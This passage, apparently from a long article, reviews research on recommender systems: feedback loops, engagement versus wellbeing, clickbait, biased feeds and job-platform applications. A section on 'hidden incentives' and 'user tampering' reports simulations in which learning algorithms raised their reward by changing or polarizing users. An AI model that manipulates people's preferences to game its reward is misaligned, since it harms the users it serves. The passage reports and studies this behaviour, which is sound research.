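where n is the item's place in the recommended order. Second place therefore counts for 57% as much as first place, and tenth place for 16%. To be chosen over the top item, an item in tenth place needs more than six times the known utility.

The team compared four common kinds of recommender, including matrix factorization and a plain popularity ranking, with a random order and an ideal order based on the true utilities. They measured how alike two users were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users consumed divided by the number consumed by at least one of them. If two people have each watched ten films and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

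When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, users' behaviour became slightly more alike than under the ideal order, then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained every round after the first ten, all four made users' behaviour more alike than the ideal order did, and the similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility also tended to be more similar to their nearest neighbour, which suggests that people with unusual tastes may have lost the most.

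Retraining on shaped data can thus make people behave alike even if their tastes never change, but the size of this effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Rank had a very strong influence, although the team reports that other rank formulas gave the same results. Users also knew, on average, 98% of an item's utility in advance, so a recommender could tell them little. On MovieLens, by contrast, much of what recommendations provided seemed to be information.

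Chaney and colleagues attribute the excess similarity to too little exploration. In a preliminary test, they found that weighting the data could both raise utility and reduce similarity.

Field evidence is less one-sided. The improvements that Netflix tested in 2025 moved viewing away from the biggest hits, so viewing can become less concentrated as engineers improve a system that learns from choices it has shaped. The test doesn't measure the effect of this feedback loop, because both groups had personalised recommendations.

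### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when something outside the loop changes the data. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed, so it added at most one clip to a feed averaging about 400 videos a day.

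The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, as did 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. The effect on total time was 0.8% to 1.0% over the next six weeks and then became undetectable. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

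Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected too few responses to change its estimate, much like the service that had stopped showing film B. The campaign produced new responses, and the recommender learned from them.

Changes in the feeds fit this account. Game videos rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07% and stayed there over the next eight weeks, while videos about books lost a little over 2% of their share. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of users who liked celebrities.

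The platform's learning is still an inference from these patterns, which could have other explanations. The clips may have worked as advertising for celebrities and similar entertainment, a possibility Luo and colleagues consider in detail. To separate this effect from the platform's learning, they divided the number of videos played by the number recommended. This share rose in almost every category, which could mean that the system had learned to pick better videos within each category or that users had become keener to watch. A late-night habit could also explain part of the result, because people may watch different things at two in the morning.

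The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the clip alone caused the increase, the figures imply that receiving one raised a user's night-time use by about 93%, which is a lot for a clip of less than 30 seconds. Random assignment still makes it likely that the campaign increased use, but the small shifts between categories are less certain because the reported standard errors don't appear to account for repeated observations of the same user.

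A feedback loop can therefore hide interests that people already have, and exploration can reveal them. But the interest that exploration apparently revealed kept people up later, the opposite of the campaign's aim. It is also hard to tell from such data whether the system revealed an existing taste or helped create a new one.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

A model that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users or because its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examine the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the population or behaviour its own data come from.

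Suppose a news site predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for readers who only follow sport, and 60% of the time for readers with varied interests. If the two groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 75%. If the varied readers leave because the site shows too much sport, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the model has not improved. The same would happen if the varied readers stayed but began to read only sport.

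Whether an algorithm acts on this incentive depends on how engineers train it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which one action lowered the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. They set the learner to count only the current round's points, so it should never have taken that action. Ordinary training usually gave the intended result, although one standard method, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs.

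The results changed with the addition of population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that gave up points early for later gains had better scores by the time they were compared, so they survived. With large populations, this unwanted behaviour became common, although every learner was still supposed to consider only the current round.

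The team then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people articles on a topic increases their interest in it, and that people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. Moving learners between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

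A/B tests could in principle have a similar effect. If a company compares two recommenders for a month and keeps the one with more engagement, it may select a version that changed its users during the test, even if nobody intended this.

### Rewards for long-run engagement

The incentive is more direct when engineers reward a system for engagement over a long period. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because the platform has more content for them. The reward therefore favours moving a user towards such a preference if that increases her total engagement.

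In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe a causal path in which a recommendation changes a user's opinions, the new opinions change how she responds to later recommendations, and those responses bring the system more reward. They call it "user tampering" when a system has both the ability and an incentive to influence people in this way. They distinguish having this ability and incentive from having learned to act on them.

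Their simulation gave each user 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two types. Partisan users became more likely to click on their own side's content each time they saw content from the other side. This rule was based on research on social media users, which found that opposing views can increase polarization. The simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%.

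An invented example shows why a system might exploit this. If a user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts, showing her 30 of them would bring 12 clicks. Suppose the system instead starts with ten right-wing posts, which she doesn't want. They bring only one click, but they raise her click rate on left-wing posts to 75%. The next 20 posts, all left-wing, then bring 15 clicks, for a total of 16, four more than if the system had shown her only left-wing posts.

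The learning algorithm found such a strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side a user was on, then showed mostly opposing content in the second quarter and content the user agreed with in the second half. It did not do this to the centrist user, whose views it could not change in the simulation.

However, a simple baseline earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then keeping to the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this worrying, because the algorithm consistently learned to polarize users when, at least in this simulation, a safer policy would have done about as well.

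### What is known about real users

All these demonstrations of learned manipulation are simulations whose designers decided in advance how people would change. They show that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect if it exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is on a real platform.

Carroll and colleagues cite experiments that provide some evidence that changing the content people see affects their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. Such experiments can show that content influences people without showing that a recommender has learned to exploit this. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

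The sleep-reminder experiment doesn't settle the matter, since it tracked what people watched rather than what they valued. Behaviour can also change because of new information. Somebody who learns that her favourite actor is in a film may watch it without any change in taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which makes sense for a simulation of clicks but hides the difference between learning something new and changing taste.

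It is also unclear how many platforms reward long-run engagement strongly enough to create the incentive. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Kuaishou uses it in OneRec, but the published reward scores individual videos by users' predicted responses, so it does not directly reward the system for making a user easier to please next month.

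A short-sighted system, which considers only the next choice, may still change people's tastes by accident. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, such a system pushed users towards one type of content, though less strongly than a system trained for long-run engagement. Removing the incentive to change tastes therefore removes only one reason to expect harmful changes.

### Judging a change of taste

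Suppose a viewer who loves documentaries comes to prefer thrillers after a year of recommendations. We ask how good a year of each would be for her out of ten, first by her old taste and then by her new one:

| | By her old taste | By her new taste |
|---|---|---|
| A year of documentaries | 8 | 4 |
| A year of thrillers | 5 | 9 |

Which year looks better depends on which of her tastes we use to judge it. If the platform surveys her at the end of the year, she will give the thrillers nine out of ten, and her viewing record will be consistent with that rating. An engagement measure has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well as long as the user remained engaged.

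They propose comparing the new taste with a "safe" one that the system didn't produce. Their measure is the value of what the user chose under the new taste, minus its value under the safe taste. If her original taste is the safe one, the year of thrillers gets a penalty of 9 − 5 = 4. But this treats every change as suspicious, including those that come from growing older or learning something.

As an alternative, they estimate how her taste would have changed if the service had recommended items at random, which they call a natural shift. If she would have given the thrillers seven out of ten under random recommendations, the penalty falls to 2. The service can't observe how her taste would have changed, so it has to predict this from past records. In the team's simulation, a model trained on such records predicted changes in taste almost as well as one that knew the simulated users' true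 behaviour. By their measure, the recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained to avoid unnatural shifts.

However, random recommendations are not a neutral standard, because they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. A move towards thrillers would count as natural on a service that has mostly thrillers. Ashton and Franklin object that the method also ignores whether the user wants to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that kept catering to his current taste would leave him stuck with it, when he would welcome help changing it.

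They argue that platforms therefore need to know people's preferences about their own preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people care how a change comes about. Someone might be glad to develop a taste for opera by learning about it, but object if a platform produced the same taste subliminally.

One might instead ask what the viewer would want if she were fully informed and had time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues argue that this standard favours reflective preferences over emotional ones, whereas some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. They also caution that a weak wish to be different shouldn't automatically override a strong desire.

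Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item might change a user and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. They acknowledge that a system might get around the consent requirement by changing what sort of person the user wants to be. Such wishes tend to be more stable than everyday preferences, but nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them. A platform could record these wishes before it recommends anything, but it would then be judging the user's new tastes by what the user wanted before seeing any recommendations.

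## Do people want what they click on?

Suppose a news site shows each of two articles to a million people, all of whom notice the headline. The first headline hints at a scandal that the article doesn't contain, and 12% of people click on it. The second is accurate, and 6% click. These data have no exposure or position bias to correct, and a system that ranks by appeal would put the first article on top. But suppose 20% of the first article's readers were glad they had read it, compared with 70% of the second's. Then 2.4% of the people who saw the first headline were glad they had read the article, compared with 4.2% for the second.

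With perfect data on exposure, the site would know exactly how often people choose each article, but it would still have to find out whether they wanted what they chose.

### Clickbait and skipped songs

The first headline is clickbait, which attracts clicks that the content doesn't justify. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) note in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* that clickbait exploits habits of mind, such as the urge to find out what a headline leaves out, and that systems trained to maximise clicks promote it.

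Some regretted clicks involve no deception. Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018), in *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, studied online news reading, where people often open an article and then find it isn't what they wanted. According to Maghakian and colleagues, the study found that readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. They take this as evidence that people click on things they already know they will dislike. A more accurate headline would help readers who were misled, but not those who knew what they were getting.

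The claim that people disliked half of the items they clicked on in some listening sessions is poor evidence of how often people dislike what they choose. It may go back to *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations* (2019), which used records of short videos and Spotify sessions to study what people do after a click. But the feedback in that work consists of skips and completions, and a listener may skip a favourite song because she heard it an hour ago. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) warns that skips are not always a negative signal, and that the same song can receive both positive and negative feedback.

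### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. Their model of a platform treats each user as two decision-makers with different aims:

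- The impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, the current item appeals to it, and the user goes straight on to the next item.
- If the impulsive self doesn't react, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Until then, each item is worth v on average to the reflective self. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could otherwise do with the time.
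- The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all. It does so only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile, including the part that the impulsive self will control.

Utility here means actual benefit, as the reflective self judges it. Each visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then wants to leave, but the impulsive self may keep her there for a further p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. This gives

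items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can observe the first quantity but not the second. Here are some invented cases with W = 1:

| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
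| Harder still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest lasts longer, but items are worth less | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In the second and third rows, visits grow from five items to eight. An A/B test that measured the length of visits would rate the two changes equally, although one raises the user's utility by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. More engagement means more utility when people stay because they find the content worthwhile on reflection, and less when they stay only because they find it hard to stop. The last row shows that engagement and utility can diverge even without an impulsive self.

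The fifth row shows what Kleinberg and his co-authors call going "cold turkey". As the content becomes harder to stop watching, visits get longer until their expected utility falls to zero. Beyond that point, the reflective self stops opening the app. A platform that kept adjusting its content to lengthen visits would see them get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

Content that is hard to stop watching can also be more enjoyable. Suppose v equals 2 + p, so that more tempting items are also more valuable, and q stays at 0.8. As p increases, utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Over the same range, visits grow from 5 items to more than 14. Up to the peak, a platform that aims for longer visits also makes the user better off.

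The platform in this model tries to maximise users' utility and goes wrong only because it assumes that longer visits are better. A profit motive could make matters worse, but removing it wouldn't solve the problem.

The reflective self decides whether to come back, so that decision is more informative than the length of a visit. Two months of improvements at Netflix raised both the hours people watched and the number of days on which they watched something, which is mildly reassuring by this standard. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, and in the table she would return whether a visit was worth 8 to her or 2.

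The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions. They assume that users correctly predict how worthwhile a visit will be on average, but real people may keep returning to an app they would be better off without. They also assume that the items don't change during a visit and that watching them doesn't change the user's tastes. Finally, they assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones.

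### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general criticism of how engineers use behavioural data. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data don't record. Engineers then have to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state, which requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour.

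They compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and the commander needs physics to convert that time into a distance, given the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what people want from their clicks similarly requires psychology, although clicks seem easier to interpret because people assume that a click means interest.

The essay's fictional "smart pantry" restocks a kitchen according to what the owner eats. It reliably orders milk, but because the owner can't resist Doritos, it also orders bigger and bigger bags of them. More data on her eating would help the pantry predict how many she will eat, but not how many she wants to eat. The same problem arises with experts. A model trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what radiologists would say, even when they are tired, but hospitals want their best judgement.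 The essay cites research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift.

Predicting more kinds of behaviour does not solve the problem either. X's feed combines 15 predicted actions into one score, but if users want something that none of those actions measures, the score leaves it out.

Position bias is an inversion problem that researchers have partly solved. Eye-tracking studies showed that people look at the top results first, and engineers used this finding to interpret clicks. The correction needed a theory of attention but not a complete theory of the mind, so Kleinberg and colleagues argue in the inversion essay that imperfect theories of temptation or habit could help too.

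### Hurried choices in a film experiment

One such theory is that people rely more on stereotypes when they choose quickly. If so, a system trained on quick choices should favour people's own social group more than those people would on reflection. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested this in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) by asking 981 people to choose four films from 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signalled race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

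Participants chose 17.8% of the films that members of other groups recommended. When they had plenty of time, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they were in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points, which is stronger evidence of a real effect.

The team then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on participants whose choices had been left out of the training. The recommender trained on hurried choices ranked films with own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

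A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points when they chose in a hurry and 0.8 points when they had plenty of time, and neither differed clearly from zero. Yet the recommenders moved own-group films up by 3.3 and 1.9 places respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. They add that a ranking can turn a small difference in probability into several places. However, a model can also turn a chance pattern in its training data into a consistent ranking, and the choices in this experiment showed no sign that hurrying increased bias. A trial registration with the same title, *Automating Automaticity* (2025), covers further online experiments.

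### Audits of Facebook

The team compared two of Facebook's ranking systems to see whether the same thing happens on a real platform. News Feed orders posts from a user's friends and learns from quick reactions to them. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey, 300 users reported more effort and deliberation over friend suggestions than over News Feed posts on all nine of the team's measures.

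For the audit, 662 people in the United States shared their screens in a video interview. They rated how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 items in News Feed that came from a person, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7. The interviewers also noted the apparent race of the person who posted each item. Some participants then went through their friend suggestions in a similar way. The team repeated the audit in India with 200 people and compared Hindus and Muslims.

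The table shows how many places higher Facebook ranked people from the user's own group, after allowing for what users said about each item:

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 places | No detectable difference; an advantage above 0.19 is unlikely |
| India, by religion | 1.11 places | No detectable difference, but an advantage of up to 0.84 is possible |

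In the United States, a difference of one place in 60 was enough for Facebook to rank the own-group posts that users least wanted to see about as high as other posts from the next quarter up on the preference scale. Users rated own-group and other posts much the same, so their stated preferences don't explain the gap. Posts from relatives don't explain it either, because the gap remained when the team excluded them.

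Bias in the ranking can then add to bias in users' behaviour. People from the user's own group wrote 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on, though the last figure comes from only 104 users.

The audits show more clearly that News Feed favours a user's own group than why it does so. As Agan and colleagues acknowledge, News Feed and the friend-suggestion system differ in many ways besides how quickly users make the choices they learn from. Participants may also have exaggerated their interest in posts from other groups so as not to seem prejudiced. The team reply that none of the 50 participants they asked guessed that the study was about race, and that the same exaggeration should have affected the results for friend suggestions. The second reply is less convincing because,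 for friend suggestions, they asked how familiar the person was rather than how much the user wanted to connect, and people have less reason to distort their answer to that question.

### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political,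 how it affected their view of each political side.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average tweet the ranking chose would be at about the 52nd percentile of the chronological tweets, and the average political tweet it chose would be at about the 43rd percentile of the chronological political tweets.

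The tweets that Twitter selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. The ranking therefore seems to have increased the time people spent while hardly raising their stated satisfaction, and while lowering it for political content.

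This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want to read about politics. But users rated the engagement ranking slightly higher overall, so it doesn't show that they dislike most of what they click on. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about 20 tweets in a row is not much like scrolling.

The team then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply, and readers saw no more tweets from their own side. Both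 feeds drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get different results.

More recently, researchers used a browser extension to re-rank people's X feeds in real time (Becker, 2025, *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*). According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, while those who saw more hostile content reported more anger and sadness. A company that judged the less hostile feed by engagement alone would have rejected it.

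### Asking users what they want

A platform could survey a small share of its users and apply what it learns to the rest. In the two-article example, the first article has 120,000 readers and the second has 60,000. If 1% of each article's readers answer a survey, the site can estimate the share who were glad they read it, with a typical error of one or two percentage points. It can then multiply each article's click rate by this share and rank the articles by the result, which puts the second article first.

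Agan and colleagues propose a more general version. The platform trains a model to predict how far people's behaviour departs from what they say they want, based on features of the user and the post, and uses the prediction to adjust the ranking. A few thousand answers could correct rankings for millions of people, if similar users and posts produce similar gaps. Nobody has to decide in advance which groups the existing system might disadvantage.

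Survey answers already affect some rankings. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* that large platforms usually score posts with a weighted sum that includes predicted engagement, checks against the platform's policies, and quality signals based on surveys.

However, surveys bring back selection bias. Suppose readers who were glad to have read an article are four times as likely to answer as other readers. The first article will seem to satisfy 50% of its readers instead of 20%, and the second 90% instead of 70%. Multiplying by the click rates gives 6.0% and 5.4%, so the site would put the clickbait first again. Inverse propensity weights could correct this if the site knew how likely each kind of reader was to answer, but that chance depends on the opinion the survey is meant to measure.

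User controls, such as a button to see fewer posts of a certain kind, have a similar limitation. They let people state a preference when they have one, but Lazar and colleagues report that only a small minority use them. A platform can follow those users' instructions, but assuming that everyone else agrees with them or is content would be a guess.

Another option is to compare behaviours that need different amounts of thought. Pausing over a post is more automatic than writing a comment, so if people favour their own group more when they pause than when they comment, the difference may indicate how much of the bias comes from habit. Extrapolating to a fully considered choice is hard because the result depends on how automatic each behaviour is assumed to be. Suppose the own-group advantage is 6 points for pausing and 3 for commenting. If commenting is half as automatic as pausing, a straight-line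 extrapolation gives a considered preference of zero. If it is only a fifth as automatic, the same method gives 2.25 points. Researchers can't check from the data whether a straight line is right, because no recorded behaviour is entirely free of habit. People may also write comments in anger, so the effort of commenting doesn't guarantee a considered choice.

### Learning what each user's signals mean

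People also use the same buttons differently. Maghakian and colleagues cite one study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube videos. A fixed formula that gives every click the same weight does not account for such differences.

Their alternative is a form of interaction-grounded learning, in which a system tries to work out from users' reactions how satisfied they were, without ever observing satisfaction itself. It assumes that a user is satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied with each item, and proceeds as follows:

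1. The system shows an item and records the user's reaction.
2. A model tries to guess from the reaction which item the user saw.
3. If the reaction makes that item more than twice as likely as it was before, the system concludes that the user was not indifferent.
4. If the reaction is one that engineers have marked as definitely negative, such as a dislike, the system counts it as dissatisfaction. Otherwise, it counts it as satisfaction.

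Suppose a service shows one of four pictures at random, each with a 25% chance. One user scrolls past all of them equally often, so her scrolling doesn't indicate which picture she saw, and the system treats it as indifference. But she zooms in mainly on one picture. When she zooms, the chance that she was looking at that picture rises from 25% to 60%, so the system infers that she liked it. For another user, a different reaction might be informative.

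Not every dissatisfied user presses "dislike", so the method gives extra weight to those who do. If engineers assume that half of dissatisfied users press it, each dislike counts as −2.

Maghakian and colleagues tested this method on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. It did about as well as the company's hand-tuned formula, with no clear difference in clicks, likes or dislikes. The method could save engineers the work of tuning, but this result isn't evidence that it makes users happier. In a separate comparison, dislikes were about 8% below the benchmark with the new method and 31% above it with a system trained only on clicks. The click-trained system didn't get more clicks, and its extra dislikes are evidence from a working service that training on clicks alone can give people more of what they don't want.

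The method needed the dislike button. A version that did not use it got 34% more dislikes than the hand-tuned formula, because it could not distinguish strong approval from strong disapproval.

The method also assumes that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content, and clickbait violates this assumption. People click on a misleading headline and then find the article disappointing. Because the click helps the model predict which article the reader saw, the system infers a strong reaction, and it counts the reader as satisfied unless she then registers a dislike. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can depend on the content and leave the problem to future work.

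### When a click doesn't show how much someone cares

A click also looks the same whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study this problem with a model in which people always choose what is best for them, because the utility that determines their choices also counts as their benefit. On each visit, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or neither according to the logit model.

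Popular items have a utility of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, so their average utility is zero. If the share is 1%, for example, those users value niche items at 99. A platform that wants the most clicks should show two popular items every time, which gets a click on about 84% of visits, but it then never learns which users would have loved the niche items.

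Besbes and his co-authors propose starting with one item of each type. The platform updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a niche enthusiast after each choice, and switches to two popular items if that estimate falls below its starting value. The platform never has to measure utility. These are the results compared with showing only popular items, when the share of enthusiasts is very small:

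| How much the next visit counts relative to this one | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The platform loses very little engagement because most users soon get two popular items again. The gain in utility is large because an enthusiast's click counts as 1 towards engagement but 99 towards utility. For the same reason, nearly all the gain goes to the enthusiasts, while everyone else loses a little during exploration. The 53% figure depends on adding up utility across people and assuming that a few of them care enormously. In further simulations with a different spread of tastes, Besbes and colleagues still found large gains in utility with little loss of engagement.

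This remedy wouldn't help the guest with the potato chips. It identifies enthusiasts by what they choose, so it would count somebody who can't resist an item as somebody who loves it.

### Which self should a platform listen to?

Most of these remedies treat a considered answer as closer to the truth than a click, but *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) points out that both kinds of feedback contain noise. People also give answers that make them look good, or describe the person they would like to be. A viewer may sincerely tell a survey that she wants more documentaries, then be too tired every evening to watch them. If the service filled her homepage with them, she might reasonably complain that it had misunderstood her.

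A quick choice can also be a good one. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues note that automatic responses usually serve people well, and can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations where people have had plenty of practice. For example, a regular listener's decision to skip a song within two seconds may reflect her mood better than her answers on a form.

Reflection doesn't always remove prejudice either. Facebook users expressed no clear preference for posts from their own race or religion, which supports the idea that the bias in News Feed came from hasty behaviour. But on Twitter, people who stopped to think still asked for more from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference. A platform that wants to show users more from the other side would have to justify it by something other than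 their stated wishes.

Lazar and colleagues define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a wider range of options and enough self-control. No survey measures these preferences directly, because respondents answer with the information, options and self-control they already have. Kleinberg and colleagues concede in the inversion essay that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and they are unsure what measuring them would mean.

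But a platform doesn't always need to know which self is right. If the next episode starts automatically, the woman who watched four episodes of a crime series at eleven at night has to act to stop. If the service waits for her to press a button, she can still continue with one tap, but she has a moment to decide whether she wants to.

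## What do applications reveal on a job platform?

Job applications depend on what people think they can get as well as what they want. A viewer can watch any film on the service, but a job seeker also needs the employer to choose her. She may skip a job she would love because she thinks she has no chance, and apply for a duller one that she could probably get. Applications may therefore be no better a guide to what people want than viewing choices are, even though applying for a job takes much more effort than watching another episode.

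### The decision to apply

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* describes this with a model in which a job seeker comes across vacancies one at a time. Each job offers her utility U, plus a random taste shock ε that stands for whatever the platform doesn't know about her reaction to it. If she applies, she gets the job with probability p. Applying costs her c, and v is the value of continuing to search. Leaving aside the distress of rejection, which the full model includes, her expected gain from applying is

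p × (U + ε − v) − c = p × (D + ε), where D = U − v − c/p

D is called the surplus. She applies if D + ε is above zero. Because of the term c/p, a job she is less likely to get has to be better to be worth applying for. With c = 0.1, c/p is 0.33 for a job she has a 30% chance of getting and 2 for one she has a 5% chance of getting.

The researchers infer utility from applications and also count it as the job seeker's benefit, so the model cannot represent applications that people regret.

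Her decision shows whether the expected gain is positive, but not how large it is. If the taste shock follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on a scale s, then

chance that she applies = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/s))

value of the vacancy to her = p × s × log(1 + exp(D/s))

The second formula averages her gain over all possible taste shocks, counting zero whenever she doesn't apply. Here are two invented vacancies with s = 1:

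| | Vacancy A | Vacancy B |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus D | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting the job if she applies | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that she applies | 82% | 62% |
| Average of D + ε when she applies | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| Value of the vacancy | 0.085 | 0.292 |

A draws more applications, but B is worth about 3.4 times as much to her. The value is the product of the three rows above it, and applications reflect only part of that product. If c is 0.1 and v is zero, A's utility is 3.5 and B's is 0.83, so A is by far the better job. A system that ranked by utility would also put A first.

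Ranking by expected hires would put these two in the right order, but it can also fail. Vacancy C, for example, has a surplus of 3 and a hiring probability of 10%. She applies for C 95% of the time, so showing it to her leads to a hire 9.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for B. Yet C is worth slightly more, at 0.305, because she gains so much if she is hired.

This is another case of the inversion problem. A platform observes applications and hires, so it can solve the problem by estimating the chance of an application and the chance that an application leads to a hire, then calculating the value from them.

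### Two experiments with the French employment service

The team tested these ideas with France Travail, the French public employment service. They began with two algorithms. One scores each vacancy by how well it fits the criteria the job seeker gave at registration. Occupation and skills make up two-thirds of this score, and the reservation wage less than 7%. The other is a neural network trained on vacancies that led to hires.

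The hire-based and criteria-based algorithms rank jobs very differently. The team compared their rankings for job seekers in transport and logistics, a sector with almost 19,000 vacancies in the region studied. On average, a person's top job in the hire-based ranking came 2,027th in the criteria-based one, and their top criteria-based job came 4,403rd in the hire-based ranking. The median estimated chance of getting the top-ranked job was 6% with the hire-based algorithm and 2% with the criteria-based one.

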